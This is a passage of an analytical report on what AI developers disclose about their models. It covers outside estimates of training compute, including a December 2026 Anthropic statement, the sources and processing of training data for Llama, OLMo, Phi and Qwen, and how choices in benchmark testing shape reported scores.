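For example, Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at up to 125 trillion operations per second, because a major company had trained the model in 2020. At an assumed 30% utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other inputs came from OpenAI's description and the chip's specifications, but Epoch had to infer the number format and the utilisation.

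Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical utilisation for large runs. Its older guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, recommends assuming 30% for language models, but lists reported rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI has utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models it has studied.

SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the total is between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate from counting operations, 2.2 × 10²⁵, falls within this range. However, both calculations rely on the same leak, so their agreement shows only that the leaked figures are consistent with one another.

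The range would be much wider without the leak. Suppose an analyst knew only that a company had trained a model on A100s for two or three months, and had to guess the rest:

| Input | Low assumption | High assumption | High ÷ low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 15,000 | 25,000 | 1.67 |
| Days | 60 | 100 | 1.67 |
| Peak speed, in trillion FLOP per second | 312 | 312 | 1 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 1.67 |
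| Training compute, in FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 |

Each guess is off by at most two-thirds, but the highest total is 4.6 times the lowest. If the three errors are independent, they will often partly cancel, and a range for the total with the same level of confidence as each input's range would span a factor of about 2.4. They won't cancel if they have a common cause. For example, an analyst who believes that a good model must have come from a huge run will tend to choose the high figure for all three inputs.

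Newer chips add a fourth uncertainty, since an analyst must guess whether the developer used the faster 8-bit arithmetic. Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, assume 8-bit training at 55% utilisation, or about 1,100 trillion operations per second per chip. By their formula, around 350 H100s could do 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, in 90 days. DeepSeek measured 385 trillion operations per second per chip when it trained V3 on similar hardware, and at that speed the job would take about 1,000 chips. An outsider who applied the paper's assumptions to a cluster of known size running at DeepSeek's speed would overestimate its training compute almost threefold.

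Malagon and colleagues cite an Epoch AI range of 1.8 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4's training compute, a factor of 1.7 from bottom to top. Epoch's own database uses three levels of confidence, each meant as a 90% interval: "Confident" (within 3 times the true value, in either direction), "Likely" (within 10 times) and "Speculative" (within 31 times). It gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative" because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, a 31-fold error around 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would allow anything from 7 × 10²³, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The narrow range is probably closer to the truth if the secondhand reports are accurate, but the wide one shows how far off the estimate could be if they are not.

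### Working back from benchmark scores

When there is no leak and little is known about the hardware, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute is known, such as Llama 3. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. Combining many benchmarks gives a steadier estimate, which Epoch checks by leaving some benchmarks out. It may also adjust the result using what it knows about the developer's chips.

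This method estimates how much compute the reference models would have needed to match a model's scores. If the model's developer has better data or methods and needs only a third as much compute for the same scores, the estimate will be three times too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by choosing reference models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as Llama 3. But outsiders don't know how much compute the most efficient developers use, so those developers' models can't be used as references.

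Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it assumed that relationship when making them. It labels the estimates so that other researchers can exclude them.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. Kaplan, in an article about how to measure AI capabilities, and Sam McCandlish, in a post on X, both said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken considerably less. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing this would hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue had become important enough to justify it. State laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to help define frontier models.

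Kaplan also argued that total training compute has become a much worse guide to capability than pretraining loss, because better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even without limiting the pace of its research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

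The statement gives an upper bound for a majority of models, but Anthropic did not name them or give a total for any one of them, and nobody outside the company can check the claim. The claim also makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company gets more out of each operation than people had thought. Still, a false figure would be risky to publish while regulators are deciding where to set their thresholds, and I see little reason to doubt the broad claim.

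McCandlish confirmed on X that the limit covers post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. This matters because developers now use much more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. If this is right, pretraining took even less compute than the totals suggest. Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately from its main figure, so a like-for-like comparison with Anthropic's numbers would widen the gap.

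Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, points out in the same discussion that the word "most" allows for exceptions, so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He thinks the limit probably applies to the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly to Opus 5.

After Anthropic's statement gave an upper bound, Nesov cut his estimate of the training compute for the Opus 4 models from 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7.3 × 10²⁵. The first estimate assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, and the second assumed about 450 billion and 60. He works partly from the profit margin on running the models, and a smaller model would be cheaper to run. To keep the margin plausible, he had to assume that Anthropic's chips run less efficiently when serving customers, at about 40% utilisation instead of 60% to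 70%. He also changed his assumption about training from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. Other combinations of assumptions would fit the statement equally well, because it gives only an upper bound.

### Why estimates may lean high

Anthropic described a consistent error in one direction, which, unlike random error, would not average out over more models. The most likely cause is the assumption that a more capable model must have used more compute. Benchmark-based estimates make this assumption explicitly. It can also influence hardware-based estimates when analysts have to choose between a smaller and a larger cluster for a model that performs well.

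A company's total spending can mislead in the same way. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You for Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 per hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 69 million GPU-hours and cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest presumably goes to serving customers and to research, so a company can multiply its computing budget many times without training a much larger model.

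According to IT之家, McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If he is right, outside estimates for OpenAI or Google could be more accurate than those for Anthropic.

### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch last updated the figure on November 5, 2026, a month before Anthropic's statement, so it does not account for that statement. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a rate of 4.6 times a year.

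Overestimates affect this growth rate only if the factor of error changes over time. If every figure since 2020 were three times too high, the rate would be the same. But the error may have grown, because developers such as OpenAI published the information needed to calculate the early figures, which are relatively reliable, while most of the recent figures for proprietary models are estimates. If the error grew steadily from nothing in 2020 to threefold in 2026, true growth would be about 4.2 times a year instead of 5, which is still inside Epoch's interval. If it reached tenfold by 2026, true growth would be 3.4 times a year, which is outside the interval.

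Anthropic's statement alone probably has a smaller effect than this. Epoch's trend follows the five models with the most compute at any time, so if some Claude models used less compute than Epoch estimated, models from other developers would replace them. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, fifty times Anthropic's limit.

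Epoch AI checked its estimate of the growth rate of training compute against growth in the number of chips, their speed and the length of training. The product of those three growth rates did not differ significantly from the direct estimate. This check is weaker for proprietary models than it appears, because analysts often calculate a model's compute from those same inputs.

Chip supply gives a more independent reason to expect slower growth. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that the length of frontier training runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Together these trends allow training compute to grow by about 3.5 times a year. To sustain growth of 5 times a year, developers would have to devote a rising share of the world's new chips to their largest runs, or get more operations out of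 each chip, for example by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so such a switch would appear in its data as growth in compute.

Anthropic's statement is a more direct problem for forecasts of how many models will pass a given compute threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It counted Grok 3, released that February, as the first. The projection assumed that the number of models near the compute frontier would keep rising. If a leading developer released most of its 2026 models below that threshold, it probably added fewer models to the total than Epoch assumed, though other developers could still make up the difference.

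Epoch and Anthropic also disagree about what the growth rate means. Epoch introduces its trends by writing that the story of AI progress "is dominated by scale", while Anthropic's Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more in recent years. Both could be right about different periods. If the leaked figures are accurate, compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which alone could explain much of the improvement. The 2026 models covered by Anthropic's statement advanced the frontier with at most about five times GPT-4's estimated compute.

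## What the reports say about training data

Better training data could explain some of the progress that compute doesn't. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta credits Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to more training, since the architecture changed little. But Meta disclosed less about this data's sources than it had for Llama 1.

### Three generations of Llama

The table compares what Meta published about each version. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and C4 is a filtered subset of it.

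| | Llama 1 (February 2023) | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | Common Crawl 67%, C4 15%, GitHub 4.5%, Wikipedia 4.5%, books 4.5%, arXiv 2.5%, Stack Exchange 2% | Public sources, none of them Meta's own products | A variety of sources, with no list |
| Subject matter | Not given | Not given | General knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, multilingual 8% |
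| Languages | English web pages; Wikipedia in 20 languages | English 89.7%, unidentified (partly code) 8.4%, German 0.17% and others | Multilingual text 8% |
| Repetition | Number of passes over each source | More weight on the most factual sources, no figures | Less weight on overrepresented topics, no figures |
| Filtering | A few sentences per source | Some sites with much personal information removed | Detailed steps, few thresholds |

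Outsiders could use the Llama 1 list to try to rebuild the dataset. *RedPajama* (2024) describes one attempt, which used the same seven sources. In the Llama 1 paper, Touvron and colleagues gave the range of years for their five Common Crawl snapshots but did not identify them. They also gave no cutoff for their quality filter, so the RedPajama team chose one that left about as much Common Crawl text as Meta's dataset contained.

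Llama 1's largest model scored a few points below Chinchilla on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Touvron and colleagues suggest that it was trained on too few books and academic papers. Its training data included 177 gigabytes of these, while competing models were trained on up to 2 terabytes of books. The 177-gigabyte figure matches the sum of the sizes Meta published for its books and arXiv papers.

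For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues replaced the earlier list of data sources with "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and added statistics about the text. Among documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contain "he" or a related form and 28% contain "she" or a related form. A classifier rated about 0.2% of the English documents it checked as probably toxic. The statistics help researchers who study bias or want to know how well the model might handle German, but they don't show how many books the training data included.

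By the reported shares, Llama 3.1 trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens of code, 42 times what Llama 1 took from GitHub. The true increase is probably smaller, because Meta sorted Llama 3.1's text by content, so the code share can include programming pages from the web as well as repositories. The 8% of multilingual text comes to 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all of Llama 1's training text. These categories don't show whether Meta still used any particular Llama 1 source.

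In their audit of disclosure, Islam and Zaman found that Llama 1 and Llama 3.1 met all three criteria on data processing, while Llama 2 met none. Of the seven criteria on how Meta acquired the data, Llama 1 met two, Llama 2 met one, and Llama 3.1 met none.

Outsiders have also tried to infer the sources of training data from tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. A common method builds a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges contains clues about the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used these clues to estimate that the text used to build Llama 1's tokenizer was 23% books and 11% web text, while Meta reported 4.5% and 82% for the model's training data. Meta probably built the tokenizer from different text than it used to train the model. For Llama 3, Meta added 27,744 merges to an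 existing OpenAI tokenizer, so only the added merges contain clues about Meta's data.

According to *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025), Falcon's developers published the share of training data that came from each source, but Google and Alibaba did not do so for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5.

### From web crawl to training set

In *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI gives document counts for nearly every step of data processing. The table shows the counts for web pages, which supplied 76% of the main pretraining data.

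| Stage | Web documents left |
| --- | --- |
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final mix | 3.15 billion |

Only 1.2% of the crawled documents reached the model.

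Before web pages can be filtered, software has to turn their code into plain text. Meta found that Markdown formatting marks hurt models trained mainly on web data, so it removed the marks. PDFs need more work. The Allen Institute collected 238 million PDFs, mostly from academic sites, and extracted their text with its own text-recognition software. The institute kept 108 million after removing duplicates, private information and low-quality files.

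OLMo 3's rule-based filters removed web pages that were too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or recognisable as spam. A language classifier then discarded pages that weren't in English. Together these filters removed 85% of the web documents. Meta instead sorted Llama 3's text into 176 languages and removed duplicates within each.

Duplicates are common because Common Crawl visits the same sites many times and sites copy from one another. OLMo 3's first pass removed exact copies, which made up 67% of its remaining pages. A second pass removed near-copies, such as one article under two different headers. A third cut recurring passages of 500 bytes or more, which removed 14% of the text but few whole documents. Meta deleted lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Manual checks showed that this removed some high-quality writing along with menus and cookie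 warnings, but its models still improved strongly.

Developers then score the remaining pages for quality, which they define differently. For Llama 1, Meta looked for pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites as references. For Llama 3, it used Llama 2 to rate sample pages and trained a smaller, faster model on the ratings. The Allen Institute's examples of good text included chatbot conversations, so its filter partly favors pages that resemble an assistant's answers. Two reports that mention "quality filtering" may therefore describe quite different data.

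The Allen Institute trained many models of 30 million parameters on different mixes of topics to choose the proportions of each. It fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mix, then searched for the best mix that its supply of text allowed. In a trial with models of 1 billion parameters, the chosen mix of web topics reduced the loss on correct answers by an average of 0.056 bits per byte of text, though results were slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The final mix repeats scarce material, with about three passes over the code collection and 4.5 over one set of mathematical web pages. The best web pages could appear up to seven times, and the worst were left out.

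Near the end of pretraining, many developers switch to a smaller, better dataset and reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. The Allen Institute used 100 billion tokens for this stage of OLMo 3. To test a candidate dataset, it typically trained a model on 5 billion tokens from that dataset and 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text. One set of rewritten mathematical pages raised the score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by 18.5 points. Meta tried practice problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and reported a 24% gain for its 8-billion-parameter model but almost none for its 405-billion-parameter model. It left such practice sets out of the final data.

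### When models write the training text

Microsoft's early Phi models relied on synthetic data, meaning text written by models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1 on 6 billion tokens of filtered code from the web and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For phi-1.5, Microsoft added about 20 billion synthetic tokens, generated from 20,000 seed topics. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the 6 billion tokens of filtered code were the only human-written part, so models had written almost four-fifths of the data.

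One way to produce synthetic training text is to pick random keywords from Common Crawl and ask a model to write a textbook chapter about them, as described in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). Other methods start from existing material. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes having a model write the task that a piece of code solves, and keeping the pair only if code regenerated from that task closely matched the original.

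Their report is unusually specific about the resulting mix:

| Phi-4 data | Share of training tokens | Distinct tokens | Passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by models | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

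Phi-4's roughly 10 trillion training tokens therefore came from only 3.3 trillion distinct ones, and models wrote at least 55% of what it read.

Microsoft repeated synthetic text so often because, in its experiments, 12 passes over a fixed synthetic set gave better MMLU scores than 4 passes plus fresh web pages. But a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic data scored 14.8 points lower than Phi-3 on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, and 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a programming test. A synthetic token can thus help more than a web token with programming and less with factual knowledge, so no single conversion rate would make the two comparable.

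Later developers produced far more synthetic text, but often gave less detail about its share of the training data. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used one model to extract text from PDFs and another to clean it up, which yielded "trillions" of tokens. Its models also wrote trillions more tokens of textbooks, questions and code. If "trillions" means at least two trillion each time, models wrote or edited at least 4 trillion of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. Alibaba doesn't report the shares, so the true amount could be much higher.

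The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text. If all of it went into the 20-trillion-token mix from which the model's training text came, about 40% of that text was synthetic. OLMo 3's main pretraining mix contained only natural text, but 58% of its later 100-billion-token mix is labeled synthetic.

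A token count helps to estimate training compute, but it is a poor measure of how much a model could learn from the text. Formulas that use only the total give the same weight to a token from a new web page and one from the fourteenth pass over a synthetic exercise. Developers can also reuse synthetic text across models, as Microsoft did when it trained a smaller model on Phi-4's synthetic data, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

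Training on synthetic text also gives a model some of the abilities of the model that wrote it. Abdin and colleagues write that earlier Phi models "largely distill" GPT-4. Phi-4, however, outscored its teacher model, GPT-4o, on some tests, including MATH (80.4 to 74.6).

Token counts are not always comparable between models, even for ordinary text. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token in English, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same number of tokens contains 24% more English text.

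### Proprietary and fully open corpora

Developers of proprietary models have usually described their training data in a paragraph or less. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on security research, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-4's data as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources". For PaLM 2, Google listed broad types such as web pages, books, code and conversations. Three years before GPT-4, OpenAI had named GPT-3's main datasets and said that the Common Crawl portion had about 410 billion tokens. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), which tests whether models repeat outdated medical advice, searched for the training sources of several models. For GPT-4o, it found little more than "a wide variety of materials" and a cutoff of October 2023.

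Fully open releases let researchers inspect the training text itself. The Allen Institute published its first corpus, *Dolma* (2024), along with the tools used to build it.

Published training corpora make some experiments much easier. In membership inference, for instance, researchers try to tell from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data. To measure how often a method is right, they need to know the true answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for these methods, built from OLMo 2's published data.

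*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. The team published scripts for rebuilding the corpus. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers to stay away, and the team applied these files as they stood in January 2025 to pages crawled in earlier years. They also used a training method meant to limit memorization, and found that it strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even when a passage had appeared 128 times.

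### Why developers withhold their sources

Copyright is the most obvious motive for vagueness about training data, although this is mostly an inference. Llama 1's list of sources included Books3, a collection of pirated books from The Pile, a public dataset. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that The Pile went offline after criticism of the copyrighted works in it, and that researchers later released The Common Pile, which contains only openly licensed and public-domain text. A court ruled that fair use did not cover Anthropic's use of pirated books, though buying access to them would have avoided the problem. A developer that names its sources may therefore give evidence to people who want to sue it.

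OpenAI cited competition as a reason for keeping details of GPT-4 secret, and that reason is plausible for training data too, because finding a good mix takes a lot of work. For mathematics alone, the Allen Institute considered 25 datasets in 80 trial runs and kept five. A rival who reads its report can skip much of that work.

Licensing can prevent a developer from sharing text. Microsoft used licensed books for Phi-4, and presumably can't republish them. Licences also restrict some synthetic data. The Allen Institute got good results from mathematics and code datasets that other researchers had made with Llama models, but it produced its own versions because of the datasets' licence terms. Its mathematics version worked at least as well as the original. Its code version raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original in a comparable trial. A longer trial with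 more of the new code data raised the score by 13.5 points.

These restrictions are a good reason not to publish the text, but a weaker reason not to describe it. A company that can't redistribute a book can often still say what share of its training data came from books, as Meta did for Llama 1.

### Can outsiders still interpret the trends?

Islam and Zaman argue that researchers need information about pretraining to interpret test results, because the choice of data affects what a model learns. Without that information, a fair test can still show that models improved, even if it doesn't show why. The information matters most for working out how much of the improvement came from scale, data and training methods.

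Alibaba reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model performs about as well as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The smaller model trained on twice as many tokens, so its estimated training compute by the usual formula was 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7.8 × 10²⁴ for the larger one. The Chinchilla formula would predict a slightly worse result from the smaller model, and better data may explain why it did not do worse.

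Qwen3 32B is 2.5 points behind on MMLU but 7.5 points ahead on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more emphasis on reasoning. More synthetic text could produce this pattern, since Microsoft found that it helped reasoning more than factual knowledge. Better training methods could also have contributed, and outsiders can't separate the two effects without knowing how much synthetic text each model was trained on.

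## How benchmark scores in the reports are produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The same model can get quite different scores on the same questions, because whoever runs the test decides how to ask them, how many attempts to allow, how long the model may reason and how to mark the answers. Results tables often summarize these choices in only a few words under the score.

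### What lies behind one number

Vals AI, a company that tests models itself and publishes its prompts, runs a leaderboard called *GPQA Diamond*. The benchmark consists of 198 graduate-level science questions from the larger GPQA set. Expert validators answered each one correctly, while at most one of three non-experts did. Vals AI asks the model to reason step by step and finish with the words "The correct answer is" and a letter. The prompt has two versions, one with only the question (zero-shot) and one that adds five worked examples (few-shot). Vals AI then uses a search pattern to find the final phrase, so a model gets no credit for a correct letter in an unexpected format.

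Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets at each question. The usual headline measure, pass@1, is accuracy on a single try. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k tries is right. Majority voting takes the most common answer from many tries. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% with one try and 62.4% with a majority vote over 32 tries.

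Reasoning can make a larger difference. Vals AI tested several models with their reasoning mode on and off. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.9% with reasoning, using about 10,500 tokens per question, and 79.5% without it, using about 2,000. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 85.4% with reasoning and 62.1% without it.

Some tests also let the model use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects, the model works inside software called a scaffold. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each leaderboard entry as a model plus its scaffold.

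Flawed grading can also distort scores. A model passes a SWE-bench task only if its repair passes tests that it never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if they are nearly impossible, even an excellent programmer could score only about 84%.

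### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to reach human-expert level on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Its report, *Gemini* (2023), gives two results each for Gemini Ultra and GPT-4:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 attempts with written reasoning, then Google's voting rule | 90.04% | 87.29% | Gemini Ultra, by 2.75 points |
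| Five worked examples, the standard method | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4, by 2.7 points |

Under Google's voting rule, the model answers each question 32 times, reasoning in writing each time. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. If not, Google discards all 32 and uses the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability without written reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

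Switching from the standard method to Google's raised Gemini Ultra's score by 6.3 points but GPT-4's by only 0.9. Most of Gemini Ultra's gain depended on the fallback in the second step, since the model scored just 85.0% with 32 attempts and no fallback.

Both rows are legitimate, but the first shows what a model can do with far more computation per question, while the second is closer to what a user gets from one quick answer. Google also ran its method on GPT-4 through OpenAI's service, which is fairer than using it only on Gemini, although Google presumably developed the method with Gemini in mind.

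Whether the model exceeds expert performance on MMLU depends on which row of the table is used. The MMLU paper estimates expert performance at 89.8%, and only the 90.04% score is higher. The difference is 0.24 points, about one standard error for a test of roughly 14,000 questions. Google's text also compares the 90.04% with a previous record of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's score under the standard method. This comparison makes the lead look like 3.6 points, more than in either row of the table.

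### Copied scores, re-run scores and error bars

Google's Gemini report compares nine models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, using five methods. Gemini Ultra's 94.4% comes from a vote over 32 attempts. GPT-4's 92.0% comes from fine-tuning and five worked examples, although the report's text describes the prompting technique as the same for both models. Claude 2's score comes from prompts with no worked examples.

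Google took some of the rivals' scores in its table from their developers' reports and measured others itself. For GPT-4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, it lists 52.9% from its own run and 50.3% from an outside paper. Gemini Ultra scored 53.2%, so its lead is either 0.3 or 2.9 points. On HumanEval, a programming test, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 by 7.4 points, based on the score OpenAI reported. Its lead was 1.0 point on Natural2Code, a new programming test that Google ran on both models. The source of the scores may explain only part of the difference between these two leads, because the tests differ and either model may have seen HumanEval questions in training.

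Developers' GPQA Diamond scores for their own models have held up fairly well in independent testing. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. But the check could only have caught large exaggerations, because Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points. A published score would have had to exceed Epoch's by at least 4 points, and for some models more than 6, to be significantly different. Of the seven scores that came from the developers themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points, though this could easily be chance.

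Google's main table of text results has no error bars, which makes small leads look more reliable than they are. If two independent GPQA scores each have a typical standard error of 2.7 points, they need to differ by about 7.5 points to be distinguishable at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the required gap, but that takes their individual answers, which a results table doesn't include.

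Tables can also compare a reasoning model with one that answers immediately. On Vals AI's GPQA leaderboard, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has no separate reasoning mode, scored 69.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% with reasoning off and 75.3% with it on, so Meta could present Maverick as ahead or behind by choosing which Claude score to show. The reasoning labels are also sometimes unreliable. Vals AI lists a September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 76.5% with thinking and 81.6% without, but both runs used about 6,300 tokens per question, so they probably involved similar amounts of reasoning and differed in score mostly by chance.

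### New tests every year or two

In 2023, developers' headline benchmarks were MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. By 2025, they had mostly switched to GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. The table shows one proprietary and one open-weight model family before and after this change. The 2023 scores come from Google's *Gemini* report, and the GPQA scores come from Vals AI. Dates are model release dates.

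| Test | GPT (proprietary) | Llama (open-weight) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | GPT-4, March 2023: 86.4% | Llama 2, July 2023: 68.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4: 92.0% | Llama 2: 56.8% |
| HumanEval | GPT-4: 67.0% | Llama 2: 29.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o, May 2024: 50.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, December 2024: 50.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5, August 2025: 85.6% | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025: 69.4% |

The later models in both families took a much harder test, so the scores in the first and last rows are similar, going from 86.4% to 85.6% for GPT and from 68.0% to 69.4% for Llama. GPT-3.5 scored 70% on MMLU but only 31% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would give 25%.

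A single report's results table rarely shows a long trend because the tests in use change. GPQA Diamond did not exist when OpenAI published its GPT-4 report in March 2023, and developers have little reason to keep reporting a test that every good model passes. To compare models from different periods, someone has to run old models on new tests, as Vals AI did, or combine many overlapping benchmarks into one index.

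Developers replace tests because they become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) treats the top models as statistically tied if

Δ ≤ z × SE

where Δ is the difference between their scores, SE is the standard error of that difference, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. High scores are not required. If the best models all cluster around 30%, the test still fails to separate them, even though nobody has solved it.

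By this rule, about two dozen models are tied with the leader on Vals AI's GPQA list, if their scores are treated as independent. Their scores range from 95.5% down to 90.9%, and each question is worth half a percentage point. Vals AI now calls the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

The other headline tests are in a similar state in 2026:

- **MMLU.** Leading models score above 90%, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors.
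- **GSM8K and HumanEval.** GSM8K had little room left even in 2023. HumanEval asks for short Python functions, which is much easier than repairing the software in SWE-bench.
- **MATH and AIME.** Epoch AI added a mock AIME to its own tests because the hardest level of MATH was filling up. The best score on that level is now 98%, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page that lists records beside that model's results. AIME probably has little left to measure either. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, cite formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.
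- **SWE-bench Verified.** The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI then stopped reporting it, because of the faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. It recommends a newer version, SWE-bench Pro.

Scores are also rising on the benchmarks that replaced older ones. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam from questions at the limits of expert knowledge, and Epoch AI lists a best score of 55%, compared with 6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

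Tests do not all saturate at once. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected mostly developer-reported scores for models released up to March 2026. The top five models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were within 1.3 points of each other, but their GPQA scores spanned 9.1 points. A table with only the coding scores would have made these models look much more alike than they were.

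### Llama 4 and LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, avoids some of these problems by having no fixed questions. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

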